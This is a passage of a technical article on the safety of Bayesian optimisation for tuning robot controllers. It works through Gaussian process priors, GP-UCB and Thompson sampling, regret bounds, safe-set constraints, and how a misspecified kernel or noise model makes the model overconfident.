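# Safety of Bayesian Optimisation on Physical Systems When the Gaussian Process Prior Is Wrong

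## Gaussian processes, Bayesian optimisation and a robot that can be damaged

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to a function that has no known formula and takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. A computer fits a probabilistic model to the few evaluations available, uses the model to choose the next input, and refits the model with the result. The idea goes back at least to 1964. In robotics it is usually used to tune controllers, where the inputs are a few numbers in the control program and each evaluation is one run of the machine. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) dates the first use on robot hardware to 2007 and reviews 110 papers that tune physical machines this way. All but one model the unknown function with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions.

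Testing a controller on a real machine can break the machine. Gradient-based tuning methods move in small steps away from a controller that already works, whereas the most informative trials in Bayesian optimisation usually lie far from it. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, observed that such trials often lead to unstable controllers and system failures early in the search. Several versions of the method have mathematical guarantees, but these depend on assumptions about the unknown function that an engineer has to make before seeing much data.

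### One gain on a robot arm

One example is a robot arm bolted to a workbench. Its controller measures how far the arm is from its target position and makes the motor push back in proportion to that distance. The constant of proportionality is the gain, $x$, which the engineer can set anywhere from 0 to 5. At a low gain, the arm lags behind its target and sags. As the gain increases, the arm responds faster, then starts to overshoot, and eventually swings so hard that it hits the bench.

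Nobody has a model of the arm good enough to locate that point, so the engineer runs trials. Each one consists of setting a gain, letting the arm follow a test path and computing a score from the recorded errors. Repeated runs at the same gain give somewhat different scores, so a trial returns

$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $f(x)$ is the true score and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The engineer has rescaled the scores so that they centre on 0 with a spread of about 1. A true score below the safety threshold $h = -1$ means a crash.

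Suppose also that, unknown to the engineer, the true score is 1 at gain 1, peaks at 1.2 at a slightly higher gain, and drops to −1 at gain 2. The score is below −1 at every gain above 2, so all of those gains crash the arm.

Berkenkamp and colleagues studied a two-gain version of this problem on a commercial quadrotor, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. Each trial was a five-second flight in which the quadrotor had to move one metre. They too defined safety by a threshold on the performance score, reasoning that an unstable controller scores far worse than a stable one if the run is long enough.

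### The model and one update by hand

With so few trials, the engineer has to assume something about how scores at different gains relate. Under a Gaussian process, the values of $f$ at any finite set of gains are jointly normal. A mean function gives the expected score at each gain, and a kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the scores at two gains. Together they make up the prior, the distribution assumed before any data. Most engineers set the mean to a constant or to zero; Stenger and colleagues found only three hardware papers that report anything else. The kernel therefore carries nearly all of the assumption. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

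$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

in which $\ell$ is the length scale. Two gains one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. At two length scales the correlation is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01, so a trial there carries almost no information about the other gain.

The choice of kernel also determines how smooth the function can be. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that random functions from a squared exponential kernel have derivatives of every order, while Matérn kernels have a smoothness setting and allow rougher functions. Practitioners usually estimate the length scale from the data, by maximum likelihood or a variant of it, but Stenger and colleagues warn that such estimates can be poor when observations are few. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed their length scale in advance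 at 0.05, on a range of gains 0.7 wide. They expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain to make a large difference to the quadrotor's performance.

After $t$ trials at gains $x_1, \dots, x_t$ with scores $\mathbf{y}_t$, the rules for conditioning normal distributions turn the prior into a posterior, which is again a Gaussian process. Its mean and variance at any gain $x$ are

$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma_n^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} \mathbf{y}_t,$$

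$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (\mathbf{K}_t + \sigma_n^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} \mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ lists the covariances between $x$ and each tried gain, $\mathbf{K}_t$ is the table of covariances among the tried gains, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise, which the model assumes is normal. The scores appear in the first formula but not in the second. As long as the kernel and noise level stay fixed, the width of the posterior therefore depends on the prior and on which gains were tried, and a surprising score leaves it as narrow as an expected one would.

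For the arm, let $\ell = 1$ and $\sigma_n^2 = 0.25$. The engineer starts with a gentle gain of 1 and gets a score of 1. The matrix in the formulas is then a single number, 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and dividing by it is the same as multiplying by 0.8:

$$\mu_1(x) = 0.8\,k(x, 1), \qquad \sigma_1^2(x) = 1 - 0.8\,k(x, 1)^2.$$

At gain 1 the kernel equals 1, so the posterior mean is 0.8, which is below the observed score because some of that score may have been noise. The standard deviation there drops from 1 to 0.45. At gain 2 the kernel is 0.61, which gives a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.84. The table adds a few more gains, with a band of two standard deviations either side of the mean and the model's probability that the true score is below −1.

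| Gain | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Modelled chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.09 | 1.69 | below 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.61 | −0.52 | 1.93 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.84 | −1.19 | 2.17 | 3.9% |
| 2.25 | 0.37 | 0.91 | −1.46 | 2.19 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 | 2.01 | 16% |

### Two rules for choosing the next gain

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed a rule called GP-UCB, short for Gaussian process upper confidence bound. One round goes as follows:

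1. Compute the posterior mean and standard deviation at every candidate gain.
2. Add $\beta_t$ standard deviations to the mean, which gives the upper bound $\mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t \sigma_{t-1}(x)$.
3. Run a trial at the gain with the highest upper bound.
4. Add the new score to the data and start again.

The confidence multiplier $\beta_t$ sets how much uncertainty counts in a gain's favour. (Srinivas and colleagues write it as $\beta_t^{1/2}$, but the plain form is now common.) With $\beta = 2$, the upper bound for the arm is highest at gain 2.25, where it is 2.19. The engineer runs that trial and the arm hits the bench. The model had given this a 6.7 per cent chance, and the lower bound at gain 2.25 was well under the threshold, but the selection rule uses neither number. Raising $\beta$ to 3 makes the choice riskier by moving it out to a gain of about 2.5, even though a larger multiplier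 sounds more cautious.

Berkenkamp and colleagues note, for example, that ordinary GP-UCB would have begun tuning their quadrotor with both gains at 0.1, which makes the vehicle unstable. It would have chosen this corner of the range, the farthest from the starting controller, because the model was most uncertain there. The researchers had left gains in the range that were certain to cause crashes, which an engineer would normally exclude. The unsafe gains that matter are the unknown ones, because no one can exclude them beforehand.

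Thompson sampling replaces the upper bound with a random draw. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, set out a Gaussian process version, GP-TS:

1. Compute the posterior, including the covariance between the scores at every pair of candidate gains.
2. Draw one random function from it. On a computer this usually means drawing a score for every gain on a fine grid, with the right correlations.
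3. Find the gain at which the drawn function is highest, and run a trial there.
4. Add the new score to the data and start again.

Kristiadi (2025), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms*, equivalently describes the rule as trying each input with a probability equal to its posterior probability of being the best. Two engineers with identical data can therefore run different trials.

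Suppose the arm has only two settings, gains 1 and 4. The drawn score at gain 1 has mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.45. At gain 4 the mean is about 0 and the standard deviation about 1, and the two draws are almost independent. The score at gain 1 minus the score at gain 4 has mean 0.79 and standard deviation 1.09, so gain 4 has the higher score in 23 per cent of draws, and the arm crashes each time. Chowdhury and Gopalan's version also widens the posterior before drawing, by a factor much like $\beta_t$. With a factor of 2, gain 4 has the higher score in 36 per cent of draws. Allowing the whole range of gains raises the chance that some untried gain has the highest score, because there are more of them. GP-UCB is no safer with these two gains. It picks gain 4 every time, because the upper confidence bound is 2.01 there and 1.69 at gain 1.

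### Regret, roughness and information

Theorists usually judge these rules by their regret. The regret of one trial is the gap between the best achievable score and the true score at the gain tried, $f(x^*) - f(x_t)$, and the cumulative regret $R_T$ is the sum of these gaps over $T$ trials. Neither definition uses the threshold $h$. A rule has "no regret" if $R_T / T$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. On the arm, where the best score is 1.2, a trial at gain 1 adds 0.2 to the sum. A crash with a true score of −1.8 adds 3, the same as fifteen harmless trials at gain 1.

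A bound on regret requires an assumption that limits how wildly $f$ can vary. One option is to assume that $f$ is a random draw from the prior. The other is to assume that $f$ is a fixed function in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains sums of copies of the kernel centred on different inputs, each with a positive or negative weight, and the limits of such sums. Many guarantees also need a known upper limit $B$ on the RKHS norm $\|f\|_k$, which measures the size of $f$ in this space.

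Kanagawa and colleagues give the intuition: the norm grows when the function takes large values and also when it is rough. For Matérn kernels it amounts, up to constants, to adding up the squared sizes of the function and its derivatives. An inequality that Chowdhury and Gopalan use makes the link to roughness concrete. For a kernel with $k(x,x) = 1$ it reads

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|f\|_k \sqrt{2 - 2k(x, x')}.$$

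If two gains are close together, the square root is small, so a big difference in score between them requires a big norm. A fall from 1 (a good run) to −1 (the edge of a crash) requires a norm of at least 1.4 if it is spread over three length scales, 2.3 over one, 4.1 over half of one and 8.1 over a quarter. The arm's score falls this far between gains 1 and 2, which are one length scale apart, so an engineer who assumed $B = 2$ would have wrongly ruled out the fall.

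A theorem proved under one of the two ways of limiting $f$ does not carry over to the other. Srinivas and colleagues point out that, for the usual kernels, a random draw from the Gaussian process has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one, because draws are rougher than the functions in the RKHS.

One more quantity appears in almost every bound. The maximum information gain $\gamma_T$ is the most that $T$ trials, placed as informatively as possible, can reduce the uncertainty about $f$:

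$$\gamma_T = \max_{x_1, \dots, x_T} \tfrac{1}{2} \log\det\left(\mathbf{I} + \sigma_n^{-2} \mathbf{K}_T\right).$$

For the arm, the first trial yields ½ ln 5, or about 0.80, nats of information. A second trial at the same gain adds only 0.29, but one at the far end of the range adds another 0.80. Once trials cover the range, each new one adds little, and this happens sooner with smoother kernels. For the squared exponential kernel with $d$ inputs, Srinivas and colleagues showed that $\gamma_T$ grows no faster than $(\log T)^{d+1}$.

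Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier for GP-UCB brings these pieces together:

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}.$$

$R$ limits the size of the noise, $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, and $B$ is the assumed roughness. The fourth quantity is the information that the trials could have supplied. $B$ is the hardest of the four to justify. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that engineers can rarely derive it from what they know about a machine.

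### Three different problems

Engineers use Gaussian processes and Bayesian optimisation for three problems that differ in how they treat a crash. In ordinary optimisation, the aim is a high score, and the optimiser may try any gain in the range. A crash is just a bad result that helps steer later trials elsewhere. The basic forms of GP-UCB and Thompson sampling address this problem.

Constrained optimisation adds a requirement on the final answer. Stenger and colleagues give the example of a limit on how far a controller may overshoot its target. The final gain must keep the overshoot within the limit, but earlier trials may exceed it. A common approach fits a second Gaussian process to the constraint. It then multiplies the expected improvement (the average amount by which a trial should beat the best score so far) by the probability that the constraint holds. On the arm, this would multiply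 the expected improvement for gain 2.25 by 0.93, a small enough reduction that the trial might well go ahead. This approach is often reasonable for a simulation, or for a machine that switches itself off before anything breaks.

Safe optimisation requires $f(x_t) \ge h$ for every trial $t$. It needs at least one gain that the engineer already has good reason to believe is safe. The usual approach then tries only gains whose lower bound is at least $h$. With $\beta = 2$, this limits the second trial on the arm to gains between about 0.2 and 1.8. A larger $\beta$ shrinks this range and so makes the search more cautious, which is the opposite of its effect in GP-UCB. As a compromise between constrained and safe optimisation, the engineer can accept a fixed number of failures.

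The arm has one score for both performance and safety, but real machines often need two. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), a follow-up by the quadrotor researchers, points out that a high-gain controller can track its path closely on average and still overshoot and violate limits on its inputs. It models each safety requirement as a separate function, so a dangerous swing counts against a controller even when its average score is good. The drawback is that each function needs its own prior.

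## What a high-probability regret bound says about a single dangerous trial

The best-known guarantee for GP-UCB is a limit on its cumulative regret. In the simplest case there are $n$ candidate gains, and the true score is a random draw from the prior. Srinivas and colleagues set the confidence multiplier to

$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{n\,\pi^2 t^2}{6\,\delta}\right)}$$

and proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

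$$R_T \le \sqrt{C\,T\,\beta_T^2\,\gamma_T} \quad \text{for every } T \ge 1, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma_n^{-2})}.$$

With a squared exponential kernel, $\beta_T^2$ and $\gamma_T$ grow so slowly that the regret bound grows only a little faster than $\sqrt{T}$. The average regret per trial therefore shrinks to zero. The best of the first $T$ trials has regret no larger than this average, so its score approaches the best achievable score as $T$ grows.

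### How the proof works

The proof starts with a confidence band that holds at every gain and in every trial at once. At a single gain, the true score is normally distributed around the posterior mean, and the chance that it lies more than $\beta$ standard deviations away is at most $e^{-\beta^2/2}$. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With the multiplier above, the chance that the true score falls outside the band at any gain in trial $t$ is therefore at most $6\delta/(\pi^2 t^2)$, and these bounds add up to $\delta$ over infinitely many trials. For the robot arm with 501 gains spaced 0.01 apart and $\delta = 0.01$, the multiplier is 4.8 in the first trial and 6.4 in the hundredth, compared with 2 in the earlier worked example.

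As long as the band holds, its width limits the regret of each trial. GP-UCB picks $x_t$ because the upper bound is highest there, so that upper bound is at least as high as the best achievable score $f(x^*)$. The true score $f(x_t)$ is no lower than the lower bound at the same gain. The regret therefore cannot exceed the distance between the two bounds:

$$f(x^*) - f(x_t) \le 2\beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t).$$

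It remains to add up the trials. The information that they supply equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)}{\sigma_n^2}\right),$$

which is at most $\gamma_T$. Every trial at an uncertain gain uses up some of this limited total, so the posterior variances at the tried gains cannot stay large for long. Their sum is at most $2\gamma_T/\ln(1+\sigma_n^{-2})$, and the sum of the squared regrets is then at most $C\beta_T^2\gamma_T$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into the bound on $R_T$, as Kristiadi shows in a readable version of the proof. For a continuous range of gains, Srinivas and colleagues apply the same argument to a grid that becomes finer over time. They also need random draws from the prior to be very unlikely to have steep slopes.

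### A limit on the sum

On the arm, the best score is 1.2 and the threshold is −1, so a crash is a trial with regret above 2.2. The proof limits the first trial's regret to 2 × 4.8 × 1, or about 9.5, which is too high to rule out a crash. The limit at a given gain drops below 2.2 only after at least seven trials at or near that gain, and if the gain is dangerous, the arm has hit the bench several times by then.

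The bound on total regret is no more reassuring, because it is compatible with a crash in every one of the first 100 trials on the arm. Its right-hand side is at least 247 for those trials, even with the smallest possible $\gamma_{100}$, and 100 crashes just below the threshold add up to a regret of about 220.

Real runs go far better than this, because the constants in the proof are loose. Srinivas and colleagues got better results in simulation after dividing $\beta_t^2$ by five. But even a much tighter bound would still allow crashes. Suppose the total regret over $T$ trials is at most $\sqrt{T}$, each crash adds 1 to it, and every other trial adds nothing. Then 10,000 trials may include 100 crashes, while the average regret is only 0.01. A run of 25 trials may include five. As the run gets longer, the proportion of crashes falls towards zero, which is all that "no regret" requires, but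 the number of crashes can keep rising. The total regret is also the same for 100 crashes with a regret of 1 each as for a single crash with a regret of 100.

*Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) proves that GP-UCB's regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, for the squared exponential kernel and for sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels. The proof separates trials that fall short of the best score by more than a fixed amount from trials that fall short by less. Nearly all of the $\sqrt{T}$ comes from the smaller shortfalls, as the algorithm makes ever finer distinctions near the peak. The larger shortfalls add up to no more than a power of $\log T$, so the figure of 100 crashes in 10,000 trials seems pessimistic for long runs. However, the fixed amount depends on features of the unknown function, such as how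 far the highest peak stands above the second highest, so an engineer cannot use the result to calculate a number of crashes.

Without measurement noise, total regret can stay within a constant bound however many trials are run. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret in Noise-Free Gaussian Process Bandits* (2025) proves this for the squared exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels whose smoothness exceeds the number of inputs. A bound of 10 still allows ten crashes that each add 1 to the total.

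### Counting only the large shortfalls

A more natural measure for a machine that can break would ignore small shortfalls. Cai, Gomes and Scarlett (2021) studied such measures, called lenient regret, in *Lenient Regret and Good-Action Identification in Gaussian Process Bandits*. A trial whose true score is within $\Delta$ of the best has zero lenient regret. If the trial falls further short, its lenient regret can be defined as 1, as the full regret, or as only the part of the regret beyond $\Delta$. With $\Delta = f(x^*) - h$, which is 2.2 for the arm, the total under the first definition is the number of crashes.

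The proof of the standard bound needs little change to limit this count. Each crash adds more than $\Delta^2$ to the sum of squared regrets, and for any $N$ trials that sum is at most $C\beta_T^2\gamma_N$. The number of crashes $N$ must therefore satisfy

$$N \le \frac{C\,\beta_T^2\,\gamma_N}{\Delta^2}.$$

For the squared exponential kernel, the resulting limit grows as a power of $\log T$, much more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. For the arm, the limit is still at least 200 crashes in 10,000 trials.

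It also keeps growing, because $\beta_T$ does. As Cai and colleagues point out, the rising multiplier eventually sends GP-UCB back to regions it has already found to be poor. On the arm, these regions include gains that have already caused a crash.

Cai and colleagues also analysed an elimination algorithm that avoids this. It permanently discards any input whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound, and otherwise tries whichever remaining input is most uncertain. The number of bad trials then has a limit that does not depend on $T$. In a simulation with 2,500 candidate inputs, the algorithm's lenient regret stopped rising by about step 700, while GP-UCB's was still rising slowly. These properties do not protect the hardware. After the first trial at gain 1, the most uncertain setting on the arm is gain 5, at the far end of the range, so the second trial is a crash. The algorithm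 also depends heavily on the right kernel. Cai and colleagues warn that with a wrong one it may discard the best input early on, or in principle every input.

No algorithm can avoid all bad trials in this setting. Cai and colleagues proved that, when $\Delta$ is small relative to $B$, for any method there is some function on which the number of bad trials is of order $\sigma_n^2/\Delta^2$ or more with probability at least $\delta$. Their proof uses functions that are flat except for one narrow bump, and the bad trials are the ones spent looking for the bump. A trial on the flat part can be bad in this sense and still do no harm, so the theorem does not show that harmful trials are unavoidable. An engineer who starts with a gain known to be safe also has information that the theorem does not assume.

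### Two meanings of δ

All of these guarantees can fail with probability $\delta$, but researchers use that symbol for two different probabilities. In the Bayesian setting, both the function and the noise are random. Suppose an engineer tunes each of 1,000 arms once, and the arms' score functions are independent draws from the prior. With $\delta = 0.01$, the guarantee holds on at least 990 of them on average. The failures need not be spread evenly. Suppose one arm in 200 has an unusually sharp drop in its score, and the confidence band has a 100 per cent chance of failing on each such arm. This is consistent with the theorem, because these arms are only 0.5 per cent of the total and the permitted failure rate is 1 per cent.

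The frequentist guarantee is the more useful one for a single machine. It treats the function as fixed, and Fiedler and colleagues stress that the probability concerns only how the data arise, mainly through noise. If the engineer tunes one arm from scratch 1,000 times, the guarantee holds in at least 990 of those runs on average. This is true for every function with an RKHS norm of at most $B$, including any of these that drop sharply.

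It requires more assumptions and a wider band. The engineer has to supply $B$, as in the multiplier given earlier, and the band widens with the information gain. Srinivas and colleagues' regret bound in this setting is of order $\sqrt{T}\,(B\sqrt{\gamma_T} + \gamma_T)$, up to logarithmic factors. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness $\nu$ and $d$ inputs, bounds of this kind need $d < 2\nu$ to show that average regret shrinks. Srinivas and colleagues add that an engineer who does not know $B$ can start with a guess and keep doubling it. This is acceptable for regret, because mistakes made under a low guess only add to the sum, but in safe optimisation such a mistake can cause a crash.

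One might expect the frequentist theorem to include the Bayesian one as a special case, since it covers every function in a large set. The infinite norm of random draws, mentioned earlier, prevents this. The reason for it becomes clear if one writes a draw as

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \sqrt{\lambda_i}\, z_i\, \varphi_i(x),$$

where the $\varphi_i$ are fixed functions that become more and more wiggly, the $\lambda_i$ are fixed positive weights that shrink to zero, and the $z_i$ are independent standard normal numbers. The squared RKHS norm of $f$ is the sum of the $z_i^2$. Each term averages 1 and there are infinitely many of them, so the sum is infinite. On a grid of 501 gains there are only 501 terms and the norm is finite, but it is typically about 22. An engineer who assumed $B = 3$ would exclude practically every draw. Fiedler and colleagues note that the posterior mean, by contrast,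 always belongs to the RKHS when the prior mean is zero. The curve that an engineer plots as the best estimate is thus a smoother kind of function than the random curves that Thompson sampling uses.

The Bayesian theorem does not imply the frequentist one either. The prior assigns probability zero to the set of all functions with a finite norm, so a theorem that may fail with probability $\delta$ could fail on every one of them and still be true. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Takeno and Iwazaki, 2026) still treats the two settings as separate for this reason.

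### How bad, and how often

Under either meaning, $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and it does not measure the resulting damage. If the band fails, the theorem sets no limit on the regret of any trial. A failure may do almost no harm, as when the band is slightly wrong at a gain that nobody tries, or it may wreck the arm. An engineer who wants to know the average loss therefore needs a separate limit on how much damage a failure can do. Iwazaki similarly notes that the high-probability bound in his own analysis does not yield a bound on expected regret, because nobody knows how its hidden constants grow as the allowed failure probability shrinks.

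The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of runs. If each run fails independently with probability 0.01, that chance is 10 per cent over ten runs and 63 per cent over 100. A laboratory that retunes its robots every week would reach 100 runs fairly soon. Independence is a reasonable assumption for frequentist guarantees, where each run has fresh noise and starts with no data. It is not reasonable for Bayesian guarantees when the engineer keeps tuning the same arm, because the function is the same each time and 100 runs may all succeed or all fail.

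One remedy is a smaller $\delta$, but this relies on the far tails of the assumed normal distributions, where an engineer with a few dozen trials has no data to check them. By the union bound, $\delta = 0.0001$ per run keeps the chance of any failure in 100 runs to at most 1 per cent. For GP-UCB, this raises the multiplier only slightly, because $\delta$ enters it through a logarithm. On the arm, the first multiplier rises from 4.8 to 5.6. Takeno and Iwazaki showed that Thompson sampling's regret can depend much more strongly on $\delta$.

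### Adding a safety constraint

An algorithm that always uses gain 1 never crashes the arm, but it also never improves the controller. It adds 0.2 to the regret in every trial, so its total regret grows in proportion to $T$ and it fails the no-regret test. The main argument for regret bounds in safety work is that they rule out methods that stay safe by learning nothing. An engineer can get safety from a separate constraint.

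Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, combined the two in an algorithm called SGP-UCB. It models the performance $f$ and a safety measure $g$ as draws from two known Gaussian processes, and every trial must satisfy $g(x_t) \ge h$. The algorithm has two phases:

1. For the first $T'$ trials, choose inputs at random from a seed set that the engineer already knows to be safe.
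2. From then on, keep only the inputs whose lower confidence bound for $g$ is at least $h$, and try the one with the highest upper confidence bound for $f$.

The band from the GP-UCB proof is also used here to establish safety. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it holds for both functions at every input and in every trial. When it holds, every input that passes the test in the second phase is safe. This guarantee applies to each trial in the run, unlike the regret bound.

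The regret guarantee, which holds with probability at least $1-3\delta$, is

$$R_T \le M\,T' + \sqrt{C\,T\,\beta_T^2\,\gamma_T},$$

where $M$ is a high-probability limit on how much $f$ varies across the inputs. The second term is the standard GP-UCB bound. The first is the price of the cautious start. Amani and colleagues measure regret against the best input that is safe by a margin $\epsilon$, and the first phase must last long enough for that input to pass the safety test. Its length grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the margin makes it about four times as long.

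A rigorous multiplier makes the test strict. Suppose the arm's single score serves for both performance and safety, and the first trial at gain 1 returns a score of 1. The algorithm's multiplier for the next trial is 5.2, which puts the lower bound at gain 1 at −1.5, so even the gain just tried fails the test. A second score of 1 would raise the bound to −0.9, enough for gain 1 to pass. With the multiplier of 2 in the earlier example, the test accepted every gain between about 0.2 and 1.8 after one trial.

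SGP-UCB also needs a varied seed set of known safe settings. If the safety measure is linear in the inputs, roughly one setting per input is enough. For a squared exponential kernel, the analysis requires on the order of $(d + \log(T/\epsilon))^d$ settings, which someone with one working controller would struggle to supply. Amani and colleagues tested the effect of seed set size in simulations with 100 candidate inputs and 500 trials. SGP-UCB had lower regret than two existing safe methods, SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt, when the seed set was large, but it did poorly when the set was small because it could not learn enough to enlarge the safe set. A version without the first phase had almost linear regret throughout.

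In those simulations, Amani and colleagues ended the exploratory first phase once the safe set had not grown for 20 trials, or after 100 trials at most. With their settings of $\sigma_n = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the theorem's formula gives a first phase of more than 70,000 trials. Ending the phase early affects the regret guarantee but not the safety test, which depends on the assumption that $g$ comes from a Gaussian process whose kernel and noise level the engineer knows.

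## How a wrong prior makes the model overconfident

An engineer with a new machine rarely knows the right kernel or noise level, and has to guess or estimate them from the trials. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, point out that existing safe methods lose their formal guarantees when such assumptions are wrong. A prior that is too smooth gives narrow confidence bands around wrong predictions, while one that is too rough gives wide bands and slow progress.

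### One score and two length scales

Consider a Gaussian process with mean zero, variance 1 and a squared exponential kernel. One noise-free trial at $x = 0$ has returned a score of 1. A score below 0 means a crash, and the next candidate is at $x = 0.1$. With a single noise-free score of 1, the posterior formulas reduce to

$$\mu = \rho, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \rho = \exp\left(-\frac{0.1^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

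where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores at the two inputs. Suppose that the engineer assumes a length scale of 0.4, but the function is really a draw from a process with a length scale of 0.1.

| At $x = 0.1$ | Assumed length scale 0.4 | True length scale 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Lower bound, $\beta = 2$ | 0.48 | −0.98 |
| Chance of a crash | 0.004% | 22% |

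The true risk is more than 5,000 times the modelled risk because the predicted mean stays too close to the good score and the predicted standard deviation is too small. A more cautious multiplier of 3 would still allow the trial, and only a multiplier above 3.9 would stop it.

With $\beta = 2$, the safety test accepts inputs up to 0.47 length scales from the trial. An engineer who overestimates the length scale fourfold accepts inputs four times as far away, up to 0.19 instead of 0.05. At the farthest accepted input, the modelled chance of a crash is 2.3 per cent, but the true chance is 43 per cent. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes the tilt and beamwidth of antennas, also reports that smoother models have narrower intervals near the data, which encourages trials farther away and raises the risk of unsafe ones.

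Suppose the engineer runs the trial at 0.1 and the score is −0.5, a crash. Under the assumed model, this is six standard deviations below the mean. The score changes only the mean, because the width of the band depends only on where the trials were. At $x = -0.1$, on the other side of the first trial, the assumed model now predicts a score of 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.08, because it extends the steep slope between the two scores. The correct model predicts 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.74, which gives an 8.5 per cent chance of a crash.

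The theoretical confidence multiplier does not depend on the measured values either. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause note in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2019) that the information gain, too, depends only on where the trials were. The other terms in Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier are constants that the engineer chose in advance.

### Smoothness, cliffs, wear and noise

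The squared exponential kernel can cause overconfidence even when the length scale seems reasonable, because its functions are so smooth that a short stretch of one determines the rest. Suppose the length scale is still 0.4 and the candidate is still at 0.1, and the engineer adds noise-free trials at −0.1, −0.2 and so on to the one at 0. The standard deviation at the candidate falls from 0.25 with one trial to 0.08 with two, 0.03 with three and 0.02 with four. Under the exponential kernel, the roughest common Matérn kernel, it stays at 0.63 however many of these trials the engineer adds, because only the nearest trial affects the prediction there.

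*Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) objects to the squared exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, mainly because local data act as global information and the variance shrinks everywhere. Matérn kernels can be overconfident too, but much less so. A simulation in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) compared kernels on the same data from a two-dimensional polynomial system. The nominal 95 per cent intervals contained only about 34 per cent of the test points with squared exponential kernels and 74.5 per cent with a Matérn kernel, although the Matérn kernel's predictions were less accurate. An engineer who chooses a kernel by prediction error alone could therefore pick the more dangerous one.

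Cliffs in the objective are a harder problem. Many controllers work well up to some gain and become unstable just above it. The usual kernels are stationary, meaning that the correlation depends only on the distance between two inputs, so the assumed roughness is the same everywhere. The inequality that links the RKHS norm to roughness implies that a fall of size $\Delta$ over a short distance $d$ requires a norm of at least about $\Delta\ell/d$. A fall of 2 within a hundredth of a length scale therefore requires a norm of at least about 200, and no finite bound $B$ is large enough for a true jump. Engineers sometimes create cliffs themselves by assigning a fixed penalty to every crashed trial. Stenger and colleagues describe this common heuristic and warn that keeping the objective smooth at the border between successful and crashed trials may take considerable expertise.

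Wear changes the function during the run, so old data becomes stale. Stenger and colleagues describe handling this by either including time in the model or deleting old trials. A model that does neither gives an old score as much weight as a new one. Suppose the engineer runs the robot arm 25 times at gain 1 while worn gears lower the true score steadily from 1 to 0. The posterior mean ends at about 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the band runs from about 0.3 to 0.7 when the true score is 0.

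The noise model can also be wrong. Most engineers assume normal noise with the same variance at every input, which Stenger and colleagues recommend as a starting point because it has only one setting to estimate. But an arm close to instability may well behave more erratically than one at a gentle gain. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 at gain 2, where the true score is −1, and the model assumes 0.5. A score of 2 or more then occurs by chance in 2.3 per cent of trials at that gain. If it is the only trial so far, a score of 2 gives a posterior mean of 1.6 and a lower bound of 0.7, so a gain close to instability looks excellent.

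Heavy-tailed noise causes similar mistakes at any gain, because a model with normal noise treats an outlier as evidence about the function. Chowdhury and Gopalan's guarantee also requires noise with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Engineers have used Student's t-distributions and input-dependent variances instead, but these have more settings and need more data to fit.

### Refitting on safe trials

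Surprising scores can widen the band if the engineer refits the hyperparameters, the model's adjustable settings, such as the length scale and noise level. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed scores most probable. It works well on the scores of 1 and −0.5 from the earlier example, where a length scale of 0.1 makes the pair about six million times as likely as a length scale of 0.4 does. But the informative score came from the crash itself, so the refit happens too late to prevent it.

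Before a crash, all the scores come from safe inputs, often close together and with similar results. Suppose two noise-free trials both return 1, and the model gives their scores a correlation of $\rho$. The log-likelihood is

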